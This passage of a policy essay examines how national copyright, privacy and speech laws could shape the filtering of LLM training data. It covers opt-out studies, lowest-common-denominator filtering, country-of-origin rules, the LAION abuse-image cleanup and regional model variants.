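- If the model really is anonymous and its later use involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use, and the unlawful training doesn't taint it.

A regulator can also order a developer to delete part of its dataset, or in serious cases the whole dataset or the model. Much as in the Munich ruling on lyrics, a European company that downloads a model can inherit a legal problem from the model's training only if personal data remains in the weights.

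There is disagreement about how often a large language model could pass the test for anonymity. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) introduces an essay by Korff, a law professor. The essay's title refers to "supposedly anonymised data", and it also covers the Digital Omnibus, a proposed set of amendments to EU digital law. The Commission's November 2025 draft of the Omnibus would confirm that a developer's legitimate interests can justify training on personal data, which would make fewer models unlawful.

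### How these rules change a corpus

Copyright and privacy rules determine which sources remain in a corpus, and different sources express different norms, so the rules could shift a model's norms without targeting any viewpoint. This is an inference from the pattern of removals. The studies described here did not measure a model's norms before and after copyright filtering.

Opt-outs from AI crawling are uneven across websites. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre and colleagues, found that between 2023 and 2024 site owners used robots.txt to close off about 5% of the text in the C4 corpus, but more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In January 2024, Wired reported on a survey of 44 leading news sites by Originality AI. Most of the sites, including The New York Times and The Guardian, blocked AI crawlers, but none of the leading right-wing American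 outlets in the survey did. A developer who respected every opt-out at that time would have shifted its supply of American news to the right. Licences can reverse such a shift, since several newspapers that block crawlers have sold AI companies licences to their archives.

State media may have even less reason to opt out, because a government that pays for its articles generally wants people to read them. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 articles about a government, 6,000 from independent newspapers and 4,000 from state outlets. If the filter removes half of the newspaper articles and 5% of the state articles, 3,000 and 3,800 remain. The state outlets' share rises from 40% to about 56%, even though the filter did not select articles by content. Waight and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment suggests which way this would shift a model's answers, though it used far more concentrated text.

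Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how opt-outs affect a model's knowledge by training 1.5-billion-parameter models with and without the pages whose owners had opted out. They found almost no loss of general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made the models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine. A change in political norms could also go unnoticed in tests of general knowledge.

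Copyright may also affect how well a model represents a particular culture. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that countries with strict rules on text mining lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. This is plausible for developers based in those countries. But because copyright is territorial, a strict Polish rule wouldn't stop an American company from copying Polish newspapers in Virginia. The rule could leave Polish users with models that handle Polish texts well enough, but whose developers made every other choice about the corpus in the United States.

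## What happens if data is filtered to satisfy every country's law?

A developer who doesn't want to choose between Thai and American law could remove every page that breaks either. Lowest-common-denominator filtering applies this approach to all the countries a developer serves. If *P*<sub>c</sub> is the set of pages that country *c* forbids, the developer removes the union

*P*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *P*<sub>n</sub>

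and keeps a page only if it is lawful in all *n* countries. The essay about the Thai king would go, and so would a Holocaust-denial pamphlet that Americans may lawfully publish and a religious cartoon that is a crime in Pakistan.

### How much would go?

Suppose 30 countries each forbid 1% of a corpus, and a page that breaks one country's law is no more likely than other pages to break another's. A page has a 99% chance of complying with each country's law and a 0.99<sup>30</sup> chance, about 74%, of complying with all of them. The developer would lose about 26% of the corpus. With 190 countries, it would lose about 85%.

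Real laws overlap, which lowers the figure. If all 30 countries forbade the same pages, the developer would lose only 1% of the corpus. Assuming that each law forbids 1% of pages is also far too high for most speech laws. If each law covered 100 pages in a million, filtering for all 30 would remove about 0.3% of the corpus.

The filters' mistakes could remove much more data. If the developer used a separate classifier for each of the 30 laws, and each one wrongly flagged 2% of lawful pages independently of the others, they would remove 45% of the lawful pages. In practice, several classifiers would wrongly flag the same court rulings and news reports, so the loss would be smaller. The developer could also train one classifier for all 30 laws, but it would have to learn 30 definitions of an insult.

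A filter can remove nearly everything on one subject while removing little of the whole corpus. Suppose 30 governments punish their critics, and a corpus of a million pages has 500 pages criticising each of them. A filter that catches 95% of these pages removes 14,250, or 1.4% of the corpus, and leaves 25 critical pages about each government. Criticism of the British government stays because no country in the example forbids it. The model would therefore learn most about the faults of governments that tolerate criticism, and someone who asked it to compare the Thai and British monarchies would get a lopsided answer.

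Some countries forbid opposite claims. Turkish prosecutors charged the novelist Orhan Pamuk in 2005 after he spoke about the mass killing of Armenians, although the case was later dropped. A Swiss court convicted the Turkish politician Doğu Perinçek in 2007 for denying that the killings were genocide. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression. A developer who filtered data to satisfy both laws, as the Turkish prosecutors and the Swiss court interpreted them, would remove much of the argument on each side.

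### Why a company might choose it anyway

A company can save money by following one set of rules everywhere, which drives the Brussels effect. Bradford (2014) writes in *Exporting Standards* that the effect requires a large market, regulators who are able and willing to enforce strict rules, and rules that target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also gain more from following one standard than from using laxer rules where they can. That is most likely when production is "non-divisible", meaning that keeping different standards in different markets would be illegal, technically impractical or too expensive.

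Bradford gives examples of each kind in an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021). Two global companies can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others, so the strictest competition authority can decide for everyone. Privacy rules can affect a product's basic design, which makes separate versions technically difficult. Even where separate versions are feasible, a company that makes them may lose the savings from producing one version on a large scale.

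Pretraining meets the technical and economic conditions well, because nobody can divide a set of weights by country and a second pretraining run costs roughly as much as the first. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares the cost of building separate versions with the cost of applying EU standards globally, including the effects of "early forking", or splitting a product early in its development. A developer who splits the corpus has to repeat almost everything that follows, including post-training and safety tests.

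A developer can comply with many speech laws by filtering a model's answers in the countries where those laws apply, which costs much less than training a second model. The Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, should therefore be stronger for laws that regulate training data, such as the EU's rules on copyright opt-outs, than for laws that regulate answers.

Bradford's theory also doesn't quite predict lowest-common-denominator filtering. With car emissions, a company that meets the strictest limit automatically meets the laxer ones. Speech laws can't be ranked on a single scale. Germany is stricter than Thailand about Holocaust denial but more lenient about insulting monarchs, so a company that wants one worldwide standard has to apply both prohibitions.

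Market size also matters. Thailand has much less power over a global company than the EU does, but its demands may be easy to meet, because few customers in Boston would notice that pages about the Thai king were missing. China has a huge market and strict speech rules, yet companies elsewhere haven't adopted those rules worldwide. Bradford thinks this is partly because technology companies want customers to associate them with European values, not Chinese censorship. Many leading American chatbots also aren't officially available in mainland China, so their developers have less reason to comply.

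### The cost of honouring opt-outs

No one appears to have trained a model on a corpus filtered for every country's law. The closest evidence comes from filters that honor crawler opt-outs. Fan and colleagues tested one that removed 8% of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of the full collection and another on the same amount of the filtered one.

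The filtered model averaged 42.8% on ten general tests and the unfiltered one 42.5%, which is no real difference. When the researchers also removed every page from 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, the average was still 42.6%. Other sites had republished articles or reported the same facts. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead it.

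The weakness in biomedicine appeared in a longer experiment. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical pages that the filter had removed. Adding those pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a test of public health and science. The researchers left open whether the gap would be larger in bigger models.

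These results suggest that a developer can lose a modest share of a corpus without much general harm to the model. They probably understate how much a filter for speech laws would harm the model's knowledge of the forbidden subjects. An opt-out removes a publisher's pages but leaves other sites' accounts of the same events. A filter for insults to the king would apply to every site that repeated them.

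*Apertus*, the report on the Swiss model, describes opt-out filtering at a much larger scale. The developers checked the current robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English domains that supplied the most text, where they could reach them. Applying those files retroactively removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. If a site had no file, they treated its text as usable. They also replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages, they dropped the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

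Apertus's opt-out filter let site owners in every country opt out, whether or not their own law gave them that choice. Its toxicity filter also didn't follow national law, because it removed the same share of German text as of Chinese text. Apertus therefore shows that a large model can meet a broad set of rules about consent and privacy, but not that it could meet every country's speech laws.

Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that a year after its release, Apertus still trailed similar open-weight models, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted the model, told Ibrahim that full openness rules out some data, which affects performance. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

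If Fan's results hold for larger models, the opt-outs can't explain most of that gap. The Swiss team also had less computing power and money than the leading companies. *Apertus 1.5* says the team doesn't aim to compete with private companies' frontier models.

### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

Companies sometimes apply a restriction to everyone even when they could easily limit it to one country. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it had to write certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A sixth name, David Mayer, had just started working again, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake.

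Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT generated the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI settled in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, to make OpenAI delete his data. According to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, the block was probably OpenAI's response to a deletion request.

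The reasons for the other blocks are less clear. Turley had complained publicly about false claims but hadn't sued, and Zittrain didn't know why his name was on the list.

OpenAI blocked these names with an output filter rather than removing them from the training data. Developers using the same models through OpenAI's API could still get the names. The company could presumably have limited Hood's block to Australia and Scorza's to Europe, but it applied both in the United States too. American users therefore lost accurate information about Hood because of a threat under Australian law. The filter also stopped ChatGPT from discussing other people with the same names, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used it to sort a class list.

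These blocks are good evidence that a company may prefer a crude worldwide restriction to a precise local one. Blocking a few names did OpenAI almost no harm, though, and it might act differently if a restriction affected a subject that many customers cared about.

Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* states that the model has no output filter, and that its developers try to meet deletion requests by updating their data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year. Each new version then reflects the request wherever people use it, but anyone who keeps the old weights still has a model trained on the deleted data.

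### When laws conflict

A developer can comply with any number of prohibitions by removing everything that any of them forbids. If Turkey and Switzerland banned opposite accounts of the same killings, a model trained on neither account would comply with both laws. Two laws conflict only when one requires what the other forbids.

China's rules require a model to answer a set of questions about Chinese politics and history. A developer could often meet this requirement with officially acceptable answers. But if another country forbade those answers, for example because they denied atrocities, no filter on the training data could satisfy both countries' rules.

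Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has argued that filtering for foreign laws can itself be illegal. On 21 August 2025, he sent warning letters to more than a dozen technology companies (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025, *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*). He was concerned that they would censor Americans to simplify compliance with laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, even where those laws didn't require it. He noted that companies have an incentive to apply "uniform policies across jurisdictions", the incentive behind the Brussels effect.

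Ferguson's argument relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. He wrote that Americans don't reasonably expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power, so such censorship may deceive them, especially if the company doesn't disclose it prominently. He added that it might be unfair to apply a foreign speech rule to people outside the country that made it. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes such uses of Section 5 as "novel legal theories".

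A developer could answer the charge of deception by disclosing that it had removed pages to comply with Thai law, but that might not answer the charge of unfairness. American law normally treats a practice as unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A user who knew about the filter could switch to another model, but the harm is harder to avoid if every large developer uses the same filter. The developer could also argue that its choice of training data is protected speech. The US Supreme Court said in 2024 that platforms exercise a form of expression when they select posts for a feed, but it wasn't ruling on training data.

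Ferguson's letter is a nonbinding warning about online platforms and doesn't mention training data. In Canada, Google couldn't show that obeying the worldwide removal order would break American law. But if courts accepted Ferguson's theory and extended it to training data, an American developer could break American law by removing lawful text for everyone to comply with a foreign law. Lowest-common-denominator filtering would then fail, because the filter itself would be unlawful in one of the countries whose laws it was meant to satisfy.

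### Removing only what everyone forbids

A developer could instead remove only what is unlawful in every country, which is the intersection of the prohibitions:

*P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P*<sub>n</sub>

If the developer removed only what every country forbids, one permissive country could keep a page in the corpus for everyone. In practice, the developer would therefore remove what nearly all countries forbid, then use output filters to handle national differences.

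Child sexual abuse material is the clearest candidate for removal. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.8 billion links to images with accompanying text, contained links to suspected abuse images. LAION, a German non-profit, had published the dataset, and developers had used it to train image models. According to Stanford's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers mainly used hash-matching, so they didn't have to view the images. They reported the links to child protection bodies in the United States and Canada.

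LAION withdrew the dataset and checked it against 16.2 million hashes from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (LAION, 2024). Together with further hashes from Stanford, these matched 2,236 links, some of which probably no longer worked.

| List | Hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
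| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

Some links appear in more than one row. The Canadian list produced about ten times as many matches per million hashes as the British one, so the choice of list mattered even for material that almost every country forbids. National law also shaped the lists' contents. LAION had to ask for a broader set of British hashes, covering categories A to C in British law, which produced six more matches.

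As a further precaution, LAION removed samples from its main research version if a classifier rated them as very likely unsafe and their text contained suspicious keywords. This removed about 65 million samples, or about 29,000 for every link that matched a list. For a stricter version, LAION removed 176 million samples, including most ordinary pornography. Most countries agree that the material on the lists is illegal, but a developer still has to decide how much lawful material to remove in order to catch images that aren't on any list.

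Countries also disagree about drawn images. Japan banned possession of child abuse images in 2014 but left out manga and animation. Britain forbids possession of some drawn images of child abuse. In 2002, the US Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on images made without real children, although obscene ones can still be illegal. A shared core of banned material would include photographs of abuse but not every drawing that Britain forbids. A developer who kept such drawings on a British server could commit a crime there, and an output filter wouldn't help because the offence is possession. For this kind of material, the developer would at least have to follow the law of each place where it stored the corpus.

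### Human rights law as a limit on filtering

International human rights law could limit what developers remove to satisfy individual countries. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 member states, protects the freedom to seek and receive information "regardless of frontiers". A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only when necessary for aims such as national security, public order or other people's reputations. The treaty binds states, but companies should also respect human rights under UN principles adopted in 2011.

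The Oversight Board, whose study found several models reluctant to criticise repressive governments, wants AI companies to use this law as their standard. It recommends that they publish a policy for handling state demands that conflict with that law, and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. It also wants them to check for human rights problems at every stage, including when they select training data. A developer following this advice would have a reason to keep the essay about the Thai king even if Thailand asked for its removal.

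But states read the treaty differently. Thailand has joined it and still enforces Article 112, which Thai officials have defended by saying it gives the king the same protection from libel as other people. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither. Liberal democracies disagree as well. Article 20 of the treaty requires states to ban advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination or violence, and the United States accepted that article only on the condition that American free-speech law came first.

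A developer could follow the Human Rights Committee, the UN experts who monitor compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In 2011 the Committee wrote that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with the treaty and expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs. It also rejected laws that punish opinions about historical facts, which, read literally, would include Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. The European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly accepted such bans. The Committee's guidance doesn't bind states in the way the treaty does, so Germany could still punish a company that followed the guidance instead of German law.

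The treaty may be more useful for deciding where to apply a restriction than for deciding which opinions are lawful. According to the Committee, a restriction must be the least intrusive one that would achieve its purpose. If a company can block an answer in Thailand, removing the essay from the corpus is more intrusive than necessary, whatever one thinks of Article 112. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because people can run them without that block. A government could then say that only changing the corpus would work, and the developer would have to argue that the law's aim didn't justify removing the text for users in every other country.

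## Should the law of the country of origin decide?

If following the laws of 190 countries is too much, a developer could follow the law of only one. The country of origin is an obvious candidate, but "origin" could mean the developer's country or the text's.

Under a country-of-origin rule, a provider has to follow only the law of the country where it is established, so a Californian developer would filter its whole corpus under American law. Under what might be called a document-origin rule, the same developer would judge each page by the law of the place it came from, applying Thai law to a page from Bangkok and German law to one from Berlin.

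If someone in Boston posted the essay about the Thai king, both rules would let the Californian developer keep it. If a student posted it from Bangkok, the country-of-origin rule would still let the developer keep it, but the document-origin rule would require the developer to remove it from the training data of a model that people use worldwide.

### One home law for online services in Europe

The EU has applied a country-of-origin rule to online services for more than 20 years. Under Article 3 of its *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), the member state where a provider is established must make sure the provider follows that state's law. Other member states generally may not restrict the service for reasons that the directive covers.

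EU member states can make exceptions only under strict conditions, which Szpunar, who later advised the court in the Hungarian publisher's case against Google, set out in a 2023 opinion. The measure must be necessary for a reason such as preventing crime, protecting minors or fighting incitement to hatred. It must also be proportionate and target "a given" service that harms one of those aims or seriously threatens to. Except in urgent cases, the state must first ask the home country to act, and must notify that country and the European Commission.

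Austria tried to regulate platforms more broadly. In 2020 it passed a law requiring all but the smallest communication platforms to set up a complaints procedure for illegal content, publish regular reports and appoint a representative. The regulator, KommAustria, could fine them up to €10 million. Google, Meta and TikTok argued that the law couldn't apply to them because the companies providing their services in Austria were established in Ireland.

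The EU's Court of Justice sided with the country of origin in November 2023, when it held in *Google Ireland v KommAustria* that a member state may not impose "general and abstract" duties on a whole category of online services if those duties also bind providers established in other member states. According to the court's *Combating illegal content on the Internet* (2023), such laws would encroach on the home country's powers, undermine trust between member states and subject platforms to several sets of rules. The ruling protected Ireland's powers more strictly than Ireland had asked, since Ireland had agreed with Austria that a general law could qualify as an exception to the country-of-origin rule.

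In June 2026 the court ruled on a challenge by two Czech companies to French age checks for pornographic websites. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *CJEU further shapes the country of origin principle*, the ruling newly established that the country-of-origin rule also covers criminal law. But The Star's *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026) reports that France can still enforce the checks against foreign sites if it first asks their home country to act and gives the required notice.

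None of these cases concerned AI, but a commercial chatbot probably counts as an online service. If Austria required every chatbot offered there to exclude Holocaust denial from its training data, it probably couldn't enforce that law against Mistral, which is established in France. Austria could ask France to act, and then take its own measures against Mistral if France did too little and the other conditions were met.

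### Why the rule works inside Europe

Austria can leave Irish companies to Irish regulators partly because the two countries' laws are fairly similar. The directive set common rules on matters such as online contracts and platforms' liability for what users post. Other EU laws require member states to criminalize child abuse images, the promotion of terrorism and some incitement to hatred. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds both countries. The Court of Justice can settle disputes about EU law, and Austrian voters help elect the parliament that passes the common rules.

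EU legislators excluded some subjects from the country-of-origin rule. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(1999)427* (2000) reproduces the list, which starts with copyright, related rights and industrial property. A German songwriter can therefore rely on German copyright against a company established in Ireland. The directive also leaves data protection to other laws. Copyright and privacy are two of the main legal reasons to remove data, so the rule would settle only part of what a European legality filter should do.

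Most of these conditions are missing between the United States, China and the EU. All three act against child sexual abuse material, but China's list of 29 risks includes political speech that the First Amendment protects. American and European laws are closer to each other, though they differ on hate speech, privacy and copyright opt-outs.

There is also little trust among the United States, the EU and China. In 2010 the US Congress passed the SPEECH Act, which stops American courts from enforcing many foreign defamation judgments against speech that American law would protect. In 2025 the chairman of the FTC warned American companies against censoring Americans to comply with European law. China blocks many foreign websites without asking their home countries to act first. No court has authority over all three comparable to the Court of Justice's authority over EU members.

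Another problem is that the country of origin may not regulate what it exports. The European rule obliges the home country to supervise services that its companies offer in other member states, but China's measures on generative AI don't cover models trained purely for export. If France deferred to Chinese regulation of such a model, it would be deferring to rules that China chose not to apply.

A country-of-origin rule might still work among a smaller group of countries with similar laws. The EU does something similar for privacy by letting personal data flow freely to countries, such as Japan, whose protection it considers adequate. But an agreement limited to democracies with similar speech laws would not cover the most important conflicts here, such as the one over Article 112.

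### Videos uploaded from India

The Delhi High Court came close to a document-origin rule in a case about Swami Ramdev, an Indian yoga teacher and businessman. It had earlier barred the sale of a book about him, *Godman to Tycoon*, unless the publisher deleted certain passages. Videos based on the book then appeared online, and Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed to block them in India but not elsewhere.

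Singh (2019), the judge in *Swami Ramdev & Anr Vs Facebook, Inc. & Ors*, divided the videos by where they were uploaded from. The companies had to remove worldwide any video uploaded from an Indian internet address, but could geo-block the others for users in India. Singh reasoned that when someone uploads a defamatory video from India, the unlawful act takes place there, whereas for a video uploaded from abroad, the unlawful act is showing it to people in India.

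She also relied on the wording of India's Information Technology Act, under which a platform that wants protection from liability must remove unlawful material from "that resource". The Act defines a computer resource to include a network, so she concluded that removal had to cover the platform's whole network. By that reasoning, a video uploaded from London would also have to be removed from the whole network, yet she let the companies geo-block it instead. The distinction in her order therefore depends on where the unlawful act happened.

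Elsewhere in the judgment, Singh wrote that Indian courts could also order worldwide removal if the data was on a computer in India. On that reasoning, an American essay might come under Indian law because a company kept a copy in Mumbai, although her order didn't go that far.

Facebook's lawyer objected that countries define defamation differently, and that worldwide orders would limit online speech to what the strictest countries allow. Singh's order partly avoids this problem because it doesn't apply Indian law worldwide to videos uploaded outside India. But it would still stop someone in London from watching a video uploaded from Delhi, even if British law allowed it.

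The order hasn't been tested much in practice. An appeal panel agreed to hear Facebook's case in 2019 and refused to suspend the order, but Ramdev's side promised not to pursue contempt if Facebook didn't comply (Bar and Bench's *Global disabling of social media posts*). In February 2025, the court postponed the companies' appeals until July because a lawyer was unavailable (Palli, 2025, *Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors*).

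Bar and Bench's *Dhruv Rathee video on Hindu deities eating meat withheld in India* (2026) reports that the appeal was still undecided in August 2026, when Google cited it in another case. In that case, Google had withheld a YouTube video in India after a complaint that the video insulted Hindu beliefs, and the complainant wanted it removed worldwide. Under Singh's rule, Google would have to remove it worldwide only if it broke Indian law and was uploaded from India.

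### Sorting a corpus by where each page came from

Suppose *O*<sub>c</sub> is the set of pages that came from country *c*, and *P*<sub>c</sub> is again the set that country *c* forbids. A developer who applied the document-origin rule would remove

(*P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *O*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ (*P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ *O*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ (*P*<sub>n</sub> ∩ *O*<sub>n</sub>)

Filtering by the law of the country of origin can never remove more than lowest-common-denominator filtering, and will usually remove much less. The essay posted from Boston stays, because Thai law applies only to pages from Thailand. Authors could also follow the law of the place where they write without worrying that a foreign government would have their work removed from every model.

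But the pages it does remove are especially valuable. Suppose again that 30 governments punish their critics and that a corpus of a million pages has 500 pages criticising each of them. If people inside each country wrote 200 of the 500, a perfect document-origin filter would remove 6,000 pages, compared with 15,000 under lowest-common-denominator filtering. All the remaining criticism would come from outside the countries concerned. A model trained on the filtered corpus, in any country, could learn what foreigners and exiles think of a government, but much less about what people living under it object to. It would still learn from that government's official newspapers, since those are lawful where they are published.

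Exiles would escape this if origin meant the place of upload, as it did in Singh's order. A Thai writer who moved to Paris could criticise the king under French law, while a friend who stayed in Bangkok could not. If origin meant the author's nationality, Thai law would still apply to the writer in Paris.

Copies are harder to classify. China Digital Times, a website run from the United States, republishes posts that Chinese censors have deleted. If the first upload determined a post's origin, a developer would have to trace every copy back to China. If the latest copy determined it, anyone could escape Chinese law by reposting the text abroad. Developers also discard duplicates, often without checking which copy came first, so their choice of which one to keep could decide which country's law applied.

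Usually the developer wouldn't know where the text was uploaded. Singh could divide the videos by place of upload because the platforms had records of their users' internet addresses. Ramdev's lawyer said that these records included phone numbers or email addresses in only some cases. A developer who crawls a page gets its web address and perhaps the server's location, which may be far from the author. Language is a poor substitute, because a filter that treated all Thai text as coming from Thailand would apply Thai law to exiles too. Even prosecutors can struggle to establish who wrote a text, as Thai prosecutors did in the case against Paul Chambers.

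Better records would make the rule easier to apply, but a list of who had criticised a king, and from where, would endanger the authors if a government obtained it.

A work's country of origin mostly doesn't determine which copyright law protects it. A French novel, for example, gets Japanese protection in Japan. Judges therefore don't have to apply French law to every French book, but a developer still faces the differences between countries that a document-origin rule would be meant to settle.

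### The case for the developer's home law

A country-of-origin rule is much easier to apply than a rule that every developer must follow every country's law. Three people in Tallinn publishing a small language model would need advice on Estonian and EU law, not on speech offences in Thailand and Pakistan. They couldn't afford to build 190 national filters, and if they published the weights, they couldn't control where people used them. A large company could pay for the extra advice, so the second rule would tend to protect the companies that already dominate the market.

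The home regulator is also best placed to check a corpus. It can usually question staff and order the company to hand over files, while an official in another country may see only the finished model. With one regulator in charge, the developer would also know whom to ask before spending money on training.

Home-law rules could also preserve some variety among models. If every developer removed what any country forbade, all models would have similar gaps. If each followed its home law instead, a reader in Bangkok who wanted criticism of the king could use a model from a country that allowed such criticism, but only if the Thai government let people use the model and the model would answer.

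The main objection is that a company can choose its country of origin. Developers already have copyright reasons to train in countries with favourable rules, and a worldwide country-of-origin rule would give them a reason to move their legal headquarters as well. EU law limits this by defining origin as the place where a company carries on its business, so moving a server isn't enough. Still, Google, Meta and TikTok all used Irish companies to provide their European services, which made one small country responsible for overseeing much of the EU's social media. A country that wanted to attract AI companies could promise not to look closely at their training data.

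A worldwide rule would also give a few states a lot of power. Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading models, so people in Kenya would mostly use models trained under the laws of countries where they cannot vote. American law would leave almost all political speech in the corpus, so following the law of a permissive home country comes close to having no speech filter. The Chinese standard would remove some political speech, at least for models offered in mainland China.

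These objections are stronger against letting home law govern everything a model does than against letting it govern only the training data. Kenya could leave the choice of training data to the developer's home country and still regulate the answers that people in Kenya receive. But Kenyans would still have no say in what was left out of the data, and Kenya's rules would be difficult to enforce against people who downloaded the weights and ran the model themselves.

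### What a developer can know before training

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list other connecting factors that could determine which country's law an AI system should follow, including where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. The deployer is whoever puts the model into use, and may be a different company from the developer. The list is about an AI system's decisions and actions, such as marketing a product, not about filtering a corpus. A developer also can't know some of these facts before training.

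| Connecting factor | Before training | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's home country | Known | Known |
| Servers holding the corpus | Known | Known, but says little about users |
| Servers running the model | Known only if the developer will host it | Known to whoever runs it |
| Deployer's home country | Often unknown | Usually known |
| Place of operation or use | Planned markets at best | Often estimated from an internet address |
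| People affected | Guesswork, except for some people named in the text | Sometimes clear from the request |

Suppose a Dutch company runs a Californian developer's model on servers in Singapore. A user in Brisbane asks the model for a satirical poem about the Thai king, which a friend plans to read aloud in Bangkok. This request involves five countries, and even "place of operation" is ambiguous, since it could mean Singapore, where the model runs, or Australia, where the user receives the poem.

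When the developer selected the training data, it could have been certain only of the American part of this. It might have planned to offer the model in Australia, and planned markets can matter before training because Chinese and EU rules both depend on where a provider offers a model. But a developer who publishes weights can't predict everyone who will deploy the model, and no developer can predict where someone will later read a poem.

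The law of the place where people are affected suits defamation and privacy best, because the harm happens there. It is also the hardest to apply to a corpus, since a page about a Maria Silva doesn't show where she lives now, and the people a model's future answers might harm may not appear in the training data.

Kolt and colleagues propose that AI systems work out which jurisdiction applies to each decision. A system could use the user's location, information about the deployer, or a contract that names the applicable law, and then consult an up-to-date database of that country's rules. A contract can't always settle which law applies, since a user in Bangkok can't escape Article 112 by agreeing to Californian terms of service. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose the jurisdiction.

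One proposal is for researchers to test whether systems can identify the right jurisdiction. A system would also need to apply that jurisdiction's law. In tests in 12 languages, models sometimes gave the American answer even when the prompt named another country.

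## Can each region have a model that follows its own law?

A developer who doesn't want one country's law to shape everyone's model can make regional variants, versions of a model or service adapted to the law of one country or region. Websites have long done something similar by hiding pages from users in certain countries. An AI developer must also choose whether the variants differ in their training data, their post-training or only the filters around a shared model. The table lists these options from the deepest change to the shallowest.

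| Method | What differs between regions | Extra cost | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | The whole model | A full training run per region | Use another region's model, or supply the missing text |
| Filtered base with pages added back | Later training | A short run per region | Use another region's model, or supply the missing text |
| Removable modules | Which parts of the weights are in use | A short run per module | Obtain the missing module |
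| Legal labels in the corpus | A marker added to each request | Labelling the corpus | Change the marker |
| Regional post-training | How the model answers | Moderate | Reworded requests or further training |
| Output filters and geo-blocking | What the user sees | Low | A VPN, or a copy of the weights |

The regional versions companies have announced rely on post-training and output filters. The methods that change pretraining come from research with other aims, and no one appears to have used them to make models follow different countries' laws.

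### Changing what each region's model learns

The most thorough method is to filter the corpus separately under each country's law and train a new model on each filtered version. The models share no weights, so Thailand's filter can't affect users in Australia. But the developer has to pay for pretraining every time. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't retrain its models for local markets because the cost would be prohibitive. A developer who did train separate models would probably start with the largest markets, leaving people in small countries with a model filtered under another country's law.

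It would cost less to train one base model on the pages that every country allows, then continue training a copy for each country. If *P*<sub>c</sub> is again the set of pages that country *c* forbids, the developer would train the copy for country *k* on

(*P*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∪ … ∪ *P*<sub>n</sub>) \ *P*<sub>k</sub>

which means every page that some country forbids, except those that country *k* forbids. Suppose again that 30 governments each forbid 500 different pages in a corpus of a million. The base model would train on 985,000 pages and each copy on another 14,500. That makes 1.42 million pages in all, against about 30 million for 30 separate models, or roughly a twentieth of the training.

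A model may not learn the restored pages as well as if it had been trained on them from the start. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medicine out of a corpus was ten times as robust against later retraining as a leading method of removing knowledge after pretraining. That robustness helps against an attacker who wants to restore dangerous knowledge, but it could hinder a developer who wants to restore lawful knowledge for users in Sydney. Filtering affects larger models more, so a commercial model might have even more to catch up on. The experiments don't show how good a model would become if its developer put all the medical pages back.

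The order of training could also distort a model's opinions. In the Llama 2 experiment with Chinese state media, the scripted articles probably had such a strong effect partly because they came last and all together. A copy that finished training on 500 pages attacking the Thai king might become more hostile to him than a model trained on the same pages mixed in with a million others. To reduce this risk, the developer could mix each restored page with nine ordinary ones. In the example, that would bring the total to about 5.3 million pages, still less than a fifth of what separate models would need.

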